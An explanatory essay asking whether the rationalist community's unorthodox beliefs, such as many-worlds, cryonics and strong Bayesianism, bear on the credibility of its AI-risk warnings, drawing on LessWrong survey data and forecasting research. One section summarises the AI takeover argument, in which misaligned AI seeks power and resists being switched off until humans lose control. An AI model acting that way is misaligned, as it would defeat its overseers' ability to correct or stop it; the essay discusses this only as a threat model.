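# Unorthodox beliefs in the rationalist community and the credibility of its warnings about AI

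## Which unusual beliefs are meant, and who holds them?

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers, programmers, researchers and readers who aim to reason better. They gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, the forum LessWrong from 2009 and related blogs. Members were among the first to warn of AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many of them also hold other views that most experts, or most informed people, do not share: that reality branches into many worlds, that people who die today might be revived in the future if their bodies are kept cold enough, and that probability theory can settle questions that no experiment has settled. Outsiders may reasonably wonder whether these other beliefs make the warnings more or less credible.

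### How the community formed

The interest in AI is older than the blogs. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the first message went out in February 2000 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and the use of technology to improve human beings. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who never attended college, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote constantly on SL4, where other people's reasoning exasperated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried to teach the list to use Bayes's theorem and failed, then worked on AI safety directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety researchers would need.

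He did this from November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's long series of daily essays there, known as the Sequences, became the seed material for LessWrong in early 2009. The essays attracted a large community of readers, according to Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019). The book edition, Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, describes them as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and substantial parts of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to work out how to do the most good.

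The essays on reasoning grew out of the concern with AI. But someone who came to the site in 2009 to read about cognitive biases would also have found material on AI risk, many-worlds and cryonics, mostly by the same man.

### The beliefs

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can cover several possible states at once and changes over time according to a deterministic equation. Yet physicists who measure the particle see a single result. One traditional solution adds a second rule, which says that the wavefunction "collapses" so that only one part remains. The Born rule gives the chance of each part surviving. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, drops the collapse rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains that under this interpretation, every possible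 outcome of a quantum experiment happens, each in its own world.

In *Collapse Postulates* (2008), Yudkowsky defends many-worlds on the ground that the laws already confirmed for small systems can hold at every scale. Collapse would be the only non-linear process in quantum mechanics and the only process in physics that sends an influence faster than light. To counter the habit of assuming collapse, his *If Many-Worlds Had Come First* (2008) imagines an Earth whose physicists accepted the other worlds from the beginning. A young man there proposes collapse but cannot say when it happens, what triggers it or why exactly one world should survive. Hanson also thinks the strangeness of the other worlds is a weak reason to reject them, but his *When Worlds Collide* identifies a serious gap: nobody has really shown how Schrödinger's equation alone yields the Born rule's probabilities. Yudkowsky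 admits that he does not know where those probabilities come from either.

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. The case for it starts from the idea that memory and personality lie in the physical structure of the brain, which may survive after the heart stops. *Information-Theoretic Death*, by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics, compares the patient to a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window. The computer no longer runs, but its disk still holds data that someone could restore with enough effort. By this standard, a person is dead only when those brain structures are too damaged to ever be reconstructed. Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice* (2008) makes the point with an overwritten hard drive, and mentions that he and Hanson agree about cryonics but disagree about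 how fast an AI could improve itself. Some 1,400 people worldwide had signed up at the time. Yudkowsky, who saw signing up as a test of reasoning as well as a medical bet, guessed that at most a quarter of them had done so for systematically rational reasons, and he treated that figure as an upper limit on how many people can reliably get an easy question right.

Strong Bayesianism is the view that probability theory is the standard for all sound reasoning, including reasoning about questions that experiments have not settled. The rule comes from Bayes's theorem:

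odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky gave an example in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. Mormons expect a burning feeling in the heart to confirm the Book of Mormon. Even a likelihood ratio of a hundred, which is generous because people have been told to expect the feeling, would raise starting odds of one to a billion only to one to ten million.

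Bayes' theorem is undisputed, but Yudkowsky wants to apply it unusually far, and *The Dilemma* (2008) uses many-worlds to argue for this. Scientists customarily accept a new theory when experiment confirms a new prediction it makes, and many-worlds makes none that anyone can test at present. A Bayesian also considers simplicity and gives lower starting odds to a theory with an extra rule. Yudkowsky holds that simplicity already settles the question in favor of many-worlds, because one could write it and its rival as computer programs and compare their length. He chose physics because it allows such clear comparisons, and he grants that in healthcare or economics nobody may be able to state formally which hypothesis is simplest. Forecasts about AI look much more like economics in this respect.

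*When Science Can't Help* (2008) applies this idea to cryonics. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect the evidence to exist by now. If snake oil cured cancer, someone would have run a trial to show it. But we wouldn't expect present technology to revive a frozen mammal even if future technology could, so the lack of revived mammals is only weak evidence against cryonics. Yudkowsky adds that the scientific verdict on cryonics is "not proven", which is different from a rejection. He ends with a grim joke about an experiment whose disconfirming result is the extinction of the species that ran it.

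Two further beliefs have less to do with technology. The first concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to humans but with no conscious experience. Few people think zombies exist, but many philosophers think they are at least conceivable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, if they are really possible, then physicalism, the view that everything is physical, appears to be false. Yudkowsky rejects the idea of zombies as confused. He argues that a philosopher's zombie copy would write the same books about consciousness, because the same atoms would move the same fingers. Consciousness would then play no part in making anyone write about it, and the philosophers who got it right would have done so by luck.

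The other is about food. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) Yudkowsky, relying on the journalist Gary Taubes, wrote that dietary scientists had ignored their own experimental evidence, killed millions of people and condemned hundreds of millions more to obesity. He thinks that when a field disregards its own data for decades in favour of what sounds intuitive, this is probably the strongest outward sign that its critics may be right. He noted that he does not accuse the AI field of this, so he cannot use the argument to support his own main cause. Critics have noticed that these views tend to occur together. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, a reply to one such critic, the blogger Scott Alexander counted four standing complaints about Yudkowsky: many-worlds, cryonics, diet and his impatience with philosophers.

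### The argument about AI

The basic argument for AI risk goes roughly like this. People will be able to build machines that outperform them at nearly every mental task, and will have strong incentives to do so. A machine that can carry out long and difficult projects has to pursue its goals persistently and find ways around obstacles. Nobody knows how to make sure that those goals are the intended ones, and intelligence alone will not supply good ones, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and influence, and with nobody able to switch the machine off (the instrumental convergence thesis). A capable enough system with the wrong goal would therefore come into conflict with people and win. Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the two theses in a journal article.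 MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) adds that human values are complicated and that a system which gets them 90% right may still lose almost everything of value.

A leading version of the argument that AI threatens humanity does not include the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or cryonics among its premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which is critical of the argument, takes this version from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and lists six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems with the right aims than systems that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale up until humanity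 has lost all control; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad objects that an agent may find power useful without being willing to seize it by any means, just as he finds money useful but would not rob a bank. People can defend or dispute this objection without taking a position on quantum mechanics.

The argument about AI also doesn't depend on whether zombies are possible. MIRI's *The Problem* stresses that goal-directed behaviour requires no human-like desires or emotions, and gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which plays relentlessly to win. A machine with no inner life could be just as dangerous, so a philosopher who thinks zombies are possible can accept every step. The claim about diet is plainly irrelevant. Strong Bayesianism comes closest to being a premise, because nobody could revise the theory after extinction, so anyone who acts on the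 argument must act before the decisive test. But acting before the test requires a much weaker principle than Yudkowsky's. Governments rely on that weaker principle when they prepare for nuclear war, without giving up the ordinary rules of science.

So if the other beliefs bear on AI risk, they do so mainly through trust. Someone who cannot check the six premises has to rely on the judgment of the people who assert them.

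### What makes a belief contrarian

A contrarian belief is a belief about the facts that most relevant experts, or most informed people, do not share. Whether a belief is contrarian can therefore depend on which experts count as relevant. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, discussed this problem in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), starting with his own atheism. If the relevant experts are the academics who specialise in arguments about God's existence, atheism is contrarian, because most of them are theologians and religious philosophers. But nearly all of the believers among them believed before they knew the arguments, and few atheists would spend a career on the subject. If the relevant experts are the people who study the fundamental nature of the universe, atheism is not contrarian. Muehlhauser cites surveys in which about 73% of philosophers were atheists and 78% of physicists and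 astronomers were disbelievers. He concedes that choosing the group in this way looks ad hoc.

The same problem is worse for AI risk. Muehlhauser expected human-level AI to have extremely bad long-run effects, while a poll of the hundred most cited AI authors suggested that they were less pessimistic. He doubted that they were the right people to ask, since they knew current methods well but had mostly not thought much about long-term effects. Those who had, himself included, had no credential and no special record of successful forecasts. People who consider advanced AI impossible also seldom make a career of worrying about it. One commenter used Muehlhauser's point about theologians against him, arguing that people specialise in AI risk because they already believe in it. Another replied that nobody is raised to fear AI the way people are raised to believe in God, so the specialists must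 at least have encountered an argument first. That reply has some force, though it does not show that the argument was good.

Poll results can also vary with the group polled. Muehlhauser mentions a poll at a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics in which no respondents thought a useful quantum computer was 50 to 100 years away. At a similar conference two years later, 21% did. He compared his own views with those of experts when an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of them existed, and otherwise remained unsure how contrarian he was.

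He also separates unusual beliefs from unusual values. Giving a large share of one's income to strangers is odd behaviour, but it need not involve an odd belief about how the world works. Cryonics involves both a factual question, whether a preserved brain keeps its memories, and a question of values, whether one would want to wake up among strangers in another century. AI risk also mixes the two to some extent. Thorstad points out that a person could accept that AI will displace humanity but deny, on ethical grounds, that this would be a catastrophe. Only people's answers to the factual questions can show whether they judge evidence well.

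Epistemic modesty means letting expert opinion, rather than your own view of the arguments, settle most of what you believe. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whom Muehlhauser quotes, proposes a version in which you start from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Hanson concludes that dissenters should admit that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and should offer outsiders some independent sign that theirs are an exception.

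### Good judgment or shared bias

Could the package (the whole set of contrarian beliefs common in the community) be such a sign? Yudkowsky's essay "The Correct Contrarian Cluster" describes two ways of coming to believe in many-worlds. One person learns enough physics and probability theory to see why the view might be the simpler one, and correctly works out which physicists to trust. The same habits would help her with other questions, so her other unpopular beliefs should also tend to be true. People like her make up the cluster. Another person likes many-worlds because he thinks it means that every world he can imagine exists, and he does not care what physicists think, so Yudkowsky would expect him to believe in homeopathy too.

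A third person might simply have read the Sequences, admired Yudkowsky, and adopted most of his opinions together. Although all three people would give the same answer on a survey, the first person's alarm about AI would deserve extra weight because of her other beliefs, the second's would deserve less, and the third's would add very little to what Yudkowsky had already said.

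## Do people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others?

LessWrong users have surveyed one another since 2009. The surveys show that the forum's regulars take many-worlds and the danger from AI more seriously than its casual readers do, and that people on the forum sign up for cryonics far more often than the general public. It is much less clear whether members who hold one of these beliefs are more likely than other members to hold the others.

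### How common the beliefs are

In 2011 Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, asked people how probable they thought various statements were. *2011 Survey Results* reports 1,090 responses. The mean probability for "The Many Worlds hypothesis is true" was 56.5%, and the median was 65%. For "Average person cryonically frozen today will be successfully revived", the mean was 21.1% but the median was only 10%, because a minority of optimists pulled the mean up. The many-worlds figures fell somewhat over the next few years. Otherwise the figures have barely changed, although far fewer people answered the recent surveys.

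| Survey | Responses | Many-worlds, mean | Cryonics, mean | Cryonics, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 56.5% | 21.1% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 51.6% | 18.5% | 8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 47.6% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2023 | 558 | 50.1% | 22.8% | 10% |
| 2024 | 279 | 48.5% | 21.7% | 10% |

By 2023 the median for many-worlds had fallen to 50%, and it stayed there in 2024, when a quarter of those who answered gave 20% or less and another quarter gave 75% or more. The 2024 survey is the most recent with results. Screwtape, the LessWrong user who now runs the surveys, held another between December 2025 and January 2026, but the forum's running list, *Surveys*, had no results for it by June 2026.

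The evidence about AI is less direct. In 2011 Alexander asked how likely it was that "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", rather than how likely an AI catastrophe was. The median answer was 80%. He also asked which catastrophe people feared most. Unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, got 180 votes, or 16.5%, slightly behind engineered pandemics on 17.8%. A year later its share was 13.5%, and environmental collapse had also overtaken it. About five in six respondents on a forum known for worrying about AI did not name it as the top danger, though some of them may still have been very worried about it, since each person could pick only one.

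Worry seems to have grown since then. The median answer to the question about survival was 30% in 2024. If that is the chance of a catastrophe, it is up from the 20% that the 2011 answers imply. The 2023 mean of 57.6% is hard to interpret because the question's heading meant the opposite of its text, a problem Screwtape fixed before the 2024 survey. The median date for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, moved from 2080 to 2040 between 2011 and 2024.

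Very few people can have been confident in all of these beliefs. One LessWrong user analyzed 822 of the respondents from 2011, and only 13% of those who answered gave cryonics a better than even chance of working. So at most 13% can have thought both that cryonics would probably work and that many-worlds was probably true. Members interested in cryonics mostly consider it unlikely to work.

But they do act on unlikely possibilities. In 2011 more than half of all respondents said they were considering cryonics, and 47 people, or 4.3% (about one in 23), had signed up. By comparison, even if the 1,400 or so people signed up worldwide in 2008 had all lived in the United States, they would have made up about one American in 200,000.

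### Regulars and casual readers

The user who looked at those 822 people compared their answers with the strength of their ties to the community, using a measure that combined karma (the points that other users award for posts and comments), how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been in the community. Respondents with stronger ties gave many-worlds a higher probability and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. They named unfriendly AI as the top risk more often and expected the singularity sooner. They were also more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it, even though they gave it a lower chance of working.

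All the differences were significant at the 1% level, meaning that if ties made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. But the user did not report the size of the gaps. With 822 people, even a correlation of 0.09 would be significant at that level, and ties would then account for less than 1% of the variation in answers. Alexander found the same drop in confidence in cryonics among veterans but warned that it could be a fluke, and it did not reappear in 2012.

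Regulars gave a higher probability than casual readers to human-caused global warming, which is the expert view, so they did not simply prefer unpopular opinions. They gave lower probabilities to God, the supernatural and intelligent aliens elsewhere in the universe. They were also more likely to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and to prefer polyamory to monogamy. These last two are not beliefs about facts, so regulars share more than a way of judging evidence.

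Alexander tried a more direct test of belief in many-worlds in 2012. He asked people whether they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and 175 said they could. They gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, against 51.3% for everyone else, a gap small enough to be chance. Belief in many-worlds was more clearly associated with time spent in the community. Some people may still have reached the view by studying the physics, as Yudkowsky's ideal contrarian does, because others may have studied it and remained unconvinced.

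### How a group can hold a package that its members do not

A survey can show a clear link between two beliefs even if they are unrelated within each group surveyed. Suppose half the people in a survey are members of the rationalist community and half are outsiders. Among members, 60% accept many-worlds and 60% accept AI risk, and those who accept one are no more likely than other members to accept the second. Among outsiders, 10% accept each belief, again independently. In the combined sample, about 53% of people who accept many-worlds also accept AI risk, compared with about 25% of those who don't.

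- Each belief has the support of 35% of the sample, the average of 60% and 10%.
- Both beliefs together have the support of 36% of the members (0.6 × 0.6) and 1% of the outsiders (0.1 × 0.1), which averages 18.5%.
- If the beliefs were unrelated across the whole sample, only 12.25% (0.35 × 0.35) would accept both.

The correlation is the excess divided by the variance of a yes-or-no answer with 35% support:

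(0.185 − 0.1225) ÷ (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.27

In this sample, 53% of the people who accept many-worlds also accept AI risk, compared with 25% of those who reject many-worlds. This difference arises only because members are more likely to hold each belief, and 86% of the people who accept many-worlds are members. Among members, those who accept many-worlds are no more or less likely to accept AI risk than those who reject it. The overall percentages are therefore not evidence that the same habit of mind leads to both beliefs.

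Whether the beliefs correlate among members of the community matters to anyone using them to judge the warnings about AI. If good judgment or gullibility produced all the beliefs, people with more of that trait should hold more of them, even among members. A correlation that disappears when you analyze members and outsiders separately supports neither explanation.

Real members' beliefs are not fully independent, but in the 2011 data, the probability they gave to cryonics working had no correlation with the probability they gave to a catastrophe. A commenter pointed out at the time that a catastrophe would destroy the freezers, so someone who expects one should give frozen patients worse odds. This effect may have hidden a weak tendency for the same people to take both ideas seriously. By 2023 the cryonics question told people to assume that no catastrophe would destroy civilisation first,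 so the newer data would allow a cleaner test.

The best evidence on the other side comes from 2012, when Alexander reported that the answers fell into two clusters. One contained God, religion and the supernatural. The other, which he called a "scifi cluster", contained cryonics, people alive today living to 1,000, many-worlds, aliens, the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and catastrophic risk. Global warming seemed to belong there too. So a member who gives one of these ideas high odds is probably somewhat more likely to give high odds to others.

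Alexander did not say how strong the tendency was. With a thousand respondents, a correlation of 0.08 would be statistically significant but too weak to predict what any particular person thinks. Some of the tendency may also come from differences between groups within the forum. In 2011 men put the chance of someone now living reaching 1,000 at 24.7% and women put it at 9.2%, and older people were more doubtful of such claims. Mixing men with women, or the young with the old, can produce correlations between beliefs, just as mixing members with outsiders can.

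Ties to the community cannot explain the whole cluster, however. Regulars gave higher odds to many-worlds but lower odds to aliens, which by itself would make people who favored one belief less likely to favor the other. Instead, people who gave higher odds to one tended to give higher odds to the other. A fondness for science fiction would explain this better, as would a habit of giving high odds to anything strange.

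### The cryonics puzzle

Alexander compared newcomers with experienced members in 2012 and again in 2013. The 2013 newcomers gave cryonics an average 21% chance of working, but none of them had signed up. The experienced members gave it 15%, and 13% of them had signed up. He explained this by saying that experienced members are more willing to act on a small chance of a very large benefit. The blog The Big Questions summarises a later version of his argument, in which active forum members put the chance at about 12% and a control group with no interest in the subject put it at about 15%. The control group dismissed cryonics because it probably wouldn't work, while the forum members thought a 12% chance of eternal life was worth the price of being frozen.

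The pseudonymous researcher Gwern addressed the puzzle in *LessWrong and cryonics*, stressing that these are averages for whole groups. Experienced members might include some optimists who sign up and more pessimists who don't. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, had checked the 2013 data and found roughly this pattern. Experienced members who had signed up were more confident in cryonics, giving it 26% on average, compared with 12% among those who had not.

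Porter's figures explain much of the puzzle, but not all of it. If newcomers averaged 21%, some of them must have been about as hopeful as the experienced members who signed up, yet they hadn't signed up themselves. Perhaps they couldn't afford to, or hadn't got round to the paperwork. Gwern suggests that the two groups may also have had different backgrounds. Early members may have included more committed transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, while many later ones arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

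To get a larger sample, Gwern pooled the surveys from 2009 to 2014, leaving out people who said they had answered before. That gave 3,920 responses, 64% of which included all three answers needed. The correlation between confidence in cryonics and willingness to sign up was 0.27 (the match with the invented example is a coincidence). Karma correlated at −0.04 with confidence and 0.06 with willingness to sign up. Both karma correlations have the signs that Alexander's account predicts, but they are tiny. Gwern points out that karma is a poor measure for this purpose, since half the users who reported a score had zero and one had 15,000.

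Gwern read the graph as showing that users with little karma gave widely varying probabilities that cryonics would work, while those with a lot of karma clustered around 12%. This counts against the theory that prominent members sign up because they have convinced themselves that cryonics will work. Gwern also wrote code to compare the explanations formally, but did not report a result.

Andy McKenzie's analysis of the 2023 survey, *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* (2024), fits the same pattern. The median estimate of the chance of success was 5% among people who were not interested, 10% among those considering cryonics and 17.5% among those who had signed up. It was highest, at 30%, among people who wanted to sign up but had not done so. In 2011, too, people who were considering cryonics gave a higher average estimate (27%) than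 the 36 who had signed up (21%). One reader of McKenzie's post thought age might explain this, since young people have less money and less reason to hurry, and can expect the technology to improve before they need it.

Cryonics therefore fits poorly with the other beliefs, because most people who sign up think the procedure will fail. At those odds, the decision depends largely on cost and personal values, so signing up does little to show how credulous someone is or how well they judge evidence.

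### Predicting rationalists from the general public

A LessWrong user called tailcalled built a statistical model that could test whether rationalist opinions are just an extreme version of some ordinary outlook, such as one common among programmers generally. The model used surveys of people outside the community to reduce about 1,000 statements, on subjects from the economy to religion, to five underlying factors. The 2023 LessWrong survey included 20 of the statements, which let tailcalled estimate where the community stood on each factor. Tailcalled then used the model to predict what rationalists would think about the other statements, and turned the 24 most extreme predictions into a quiz.

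The quiz did a poor job of recognising rationalists. By tailcalled's own reckoning a typical one would score only a little above 12 out of 24. One person who scored 11 felt close to the median rationalist, and another who scored 21 was surprised, having often been voted down on the forum for dissenting. Several readers objected that some of the "correct" answers went against what LessWrong teaches, such as the claim that stories about ghosts are no evidence at all for ghosts. (A Bayesian would call them very weak evidence.)

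A handful of scores from volunteers proves little, and tailcalled had deliberately picked extreme predictions to find where the model would fail. But tailcalled also argued more generally that a five-factor model drawn from the general public cannot capture ideas that only a small group has developed. A firm opinion about the collapse of the wavefunction is surely such an idea.

### What nobody has asked

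The people who answer these surveys choose to do so, and they are not typical users. In 2024, 27% said they had written a post that made the forum's front page, which Screwtape refused to believe of users in general. The number of responses also fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 279 in 2024, so a change between surveys may only reflect who responded. The 2012 and 2023 surveys included a question on whether people avoid meat, but the answers don't show whether they think dietary scientists have misread their evidence. The surveys of 2011, 2012, 2023 and 2024 had no questions on zombies or strong Bayesianism, so correlations cannot be calculated for half the package.

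Comparison groups are scarce too. The most promising is the readership of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people took part, and about 5,500 agreed to let him publish their answers. In the published data, about 13% call themselves rationalists or LessWrongers, 44% say "sorta" and 44% say no. These readers would be a useful intermediate group between rationalists and the general public for any belief the survey covers.

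Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious survey when he wrote about the correct contrarian cluster. He wanted to put many disputed questions to many people, including some anchor questions whose answers he takes as known, and see whether those who got the anchors right also agreed about the rest. Nobody appears to have run such a survey. It would also need to include a question about what people believed before they came to LessWrong, to distinguish those who worked out the answers from those who took them from the Sequences. LessWrong's surveys record how long people have been around and how much of the Sequences they have read, but not their earlier beliefs.

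## Can holding several unpopular beliefs be a sign of good judgment?

It can, if the beliefs are true and hard to reach except by reasoning well. Someone who was right about three questions that most people got wrong may have a skill that helps with a fourth. The survey Yudkowsky proposed in 2009 was meant to find such people. To use it, an outsider would already have to know which unpopular beliefs are true and have some reason to think that good judgment in one subject carries over to another.

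### Yudkowsky's argument

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky guesses that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because willingness to state unpopular views is a lasting character trait. He calls this general tendency the c-factor. He says that finding contrarian opinions in separate, uncorrelated groups would show that there is no c-factor.

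So far the argument counts against contrarians, since one odd belief predicts others and most odd beliefs are false. Yudkowsky then looks among the contrarians for a smaller group who hold their views for good reasons. He grants that most true knowledge is not contrarian and that the majority is right about most things. But he thinks some of the exceptions matter enormously, and lists religion, cryonics and diet.

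He needed anchor questions to find the smaller group, but could think of only three good ones. His answers were that there is no God, many-worlds is true, and philosophical zombies are a mistake. He considered natural selection just as certain, but the wrong kind of controversy for identifying unusually good judges. He left out cryonics because it depends partly on values and on guesses about society. He also noticed that his three anchors have more in common with one another than with a subject like diet. Adding more varied questions, such as whether Rorschach inkblots work as a psychological test, would help, but each addition makes it more likely that one of the anchors is wrong.

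The last step is to see what people who get the anchors right believe about something else. Yudkowsky's example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, which nearly all physicists reject. If a poll of ten thousand educated people showed that atheists who accept many-worlds and reject zombies were much likelier than the average contrarian to believe in cold fusion, he says he would think about looking into the subject more deeply, though he does not say it would convince him. He also suggests asking a thousand economists whether they have a strong opinion on many-worlds, and seeing whether those who favour it expect a different future for the economy.

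He did not want to rely heavily on any of this and preferred to examine the arguments themselves, writing that "meta should be spice, not meat". He also admitted that his complaint about experts ignoring their own data did not help him with AI.

### The general factor of correctness

Scott Alexander restated the idea in 2015 by comparing it to intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor general intelligence. Alexander wondered whether there is also a general factor of correctness that makes people who are right about one controversy tend to be right about unrelated ones.

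His example comes from archaeology. Most archaeologists once believed that the Clovis people, who lived about 13,000 years ago, were the first Americans. The evidence now favours earlier settlement. If people who are right in one field tend to be right in others, the economists who believed in earlier settlement while it was still a fringe view should be slightly better at economics than their colleagues. Someone who knew no economics could then use economists' views on ancient migration to decide which of them to trust about the minimum wage.

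Alexander saw four problems with measuring such a factor. One is that counting right answers would mostly reward people who agree with experts, because experts are usually right. He would therefore score only disagreements with the expert consensus, adding points when the person was right and subtracting them when the person was wrong. Someone who always sided with the experts would score zero.

The factor might also just be intelligence or education. Less intelligent people may hold more false beliefs on average, even though brilliant people sometimes hold them too. Newton pursued alchemy, and the chemist Linus Pauling thought that enormous doses of vitamin C would keep people healthy, but people remember such cases because they are striking.

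The correlation may come entirely from people with poor judgment. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology may well be worse than average at judging everything else, and someone with severe delusions will be wrong about many things. That would produce a general factor without showing that anyone has unusually good judgment. An outsider could use it to avoid cranks, but not to choose between a gifted contrarian and a sensible person who follows the textbooks.

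Finally, Alexander was unsure how to separate correctness from calibration. If Alice gives the Greek economy a 90% chance of collapse and Bob gives it 80%, one of them may just be a little too confident or too cautious. If Bob says 10%, they plainly disagree about Greece. Calibration improves with practice, and it would be unsurprising to find that people who are good with probabilities on one question are also good with them on others.

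### What the survey data show

Alexander looked for the factor in LessWrong's survey data, probably those of 2014, when respondents answered ten trivia questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. He made up what he called a very ad hoc measure of calibration and compared it with people's opinions. All the links he reported were weak. ("Human biodiversity" is a movement that attributes differences between races largely to genes.)

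| Better calibrated people tended to have | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| A higher IQ | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| More belief in human-caused global warming | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| Less support for human biodiversity | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| More fear of a global catastrophe | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| More support for immigration | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The links with opinions did not depend on IQ, as would be expected if a separate factor explained them. But the link with immigration only just passed the usual 5% significance test, and anyone who tests dozens of survey questions will find a few links that strong by chance.

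The figure for catastrophe needs some care, because Alexander printed it as −0.08 while describing it as a link with *higher* belief in catastrophe. The minus sign looks like a slip but probably isn't one. In *2014 Survey Results*, the answers labelled "P Global Catastrophic Risk" have a mean of 72% and a median of 80%. Those numbers are close to the 2011 answers about humanity's chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe, and they would be astonishing as estimates of the chance of having one. So the question almost certainly asked about survival, and better calibrated people gave survival slightly lower odds. The same label seems to have caused confusion in the survey report itself, which calls it weird that belief in catastrophe goes with *less* agreement with the Sequences. Once the scale is turned round, the oddity disappears. (Alexander also printed a plain 0.1 for *lower* support for human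 biodiversity, so his words are a better guide than his signs.)

Other attempts to measure calibration in the 2014 data gave different results. The survey report found no link between calibration and IQ. It originally reported a link between calibration and belief in many-worlds, then withdrew it as an artifact. A commenter had noticed that the people with the worst calibration scores also gave many-worlds extremely low odds, apparently because they had answered in fractions where the survey wanted percentages. Someone who wrote 0.99 to mean "nearly certain" would be recorded as giving odds below 1%, and so look badly calibrated. If they wrote 0.5 for many-worlds, they would also look like a firm disbeliever. When the commenter dropped the 30 lowest scorers, the link reversed, and people with better scores gave many-worlds slightly lower odds.

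Alexander did not mention removing these people, so the same mistake could have inflated his figure for global warming. But it could not have produced his figure for catastrophe, because it would have shifted that figure in the opposite direction.

Another commenter cleaned the data and measured overconfidence, the gap between how many answers people expected to get right (4.79 out of 10 on average) and how many they got right (4.40). Overconfident people tended to have lower IQs and to give cryonics better odds, with a correlation of 0.12. Overconfidence had no significant link to their other probability estimates, including those for many-worlds and catastrophe. If anything, this is weak evidence that confidence in cryonics goes with worse judgment, though it may only mean that some people write down high numbers for everything.

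The 2014 survey gives a clearer picture than the earlier ones of how far the beliefs go together within the forum. Respondents rated MIRI's mission, a fair stand-in for concern about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating had a correlation of 0.26 with belief in many-worlds and 0.22 with confidence in cryonics, and those two beliefs had a correlation of 0.20 with each other. So there is something like a c-factor among LessWrong users, which the survey report called the "Agrees with the Sequences Factor", though even the largest of these correlations accounts for only 7% of the variation.

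The survey also covered two of Yudkowsky's anchors, many-worlds and the existence of God. People who gave higher odds to many-worlds tended to give lower odds to God, as he would expect, but the correlation was only −0.14. Nearly everyone on the forum puts the odds of God's existence close to zero, and so little variation can make a correlation weaker. A broader poll might show a stronger link.

### Does accuracy carry over between subjects?

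The evidence that most impressed Alexander came from outside the community. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events in the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run with funding from an American intelligence agency. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed ahead of the rest three years in a row. Their lead lasted too long to be explained by luck. Many of them had no special knowledge of international affairs, and one profiled in the press was a pharmacist.

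Alexander also repeated a report that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by as much as 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, calls this a common misconception. The 30% figure comes from a comparison that used the project's best method of combining many people's forecasts, so it does not show how one talented amateur compares with one analyst. The review found surprisingly few studies that compared generalists with experts, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

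The tournament's questions were all geopolitical, and Alexander wanted to see the same people predict sports results, industry trends and what the next space probe would find. Mellers, Baker and colleagues later tested parts of this in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017). They gave superforecasters laboratory tasks that measured whether their judgments followed the rules of logic and probability, whether they treated similar cases alike and whether they told different cases apart. The superforecasters matched or beat both weaker forecasters and undergraduates on all three measures.

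A one-hour test gives stronger support to the idea of a general skill. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. Respect for base rates (how often things of a given kind usually happen) and skill at Bayesian reasoning both predicted accuracy, even after allowing for general intelligence. That is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for when he tried to teach people Bayes's theorem. However, Schuler and colleagues found that training in probability may not help once forecasters' scores properly account for timing, so people who have the skill may not have learned it from a course or a blog.

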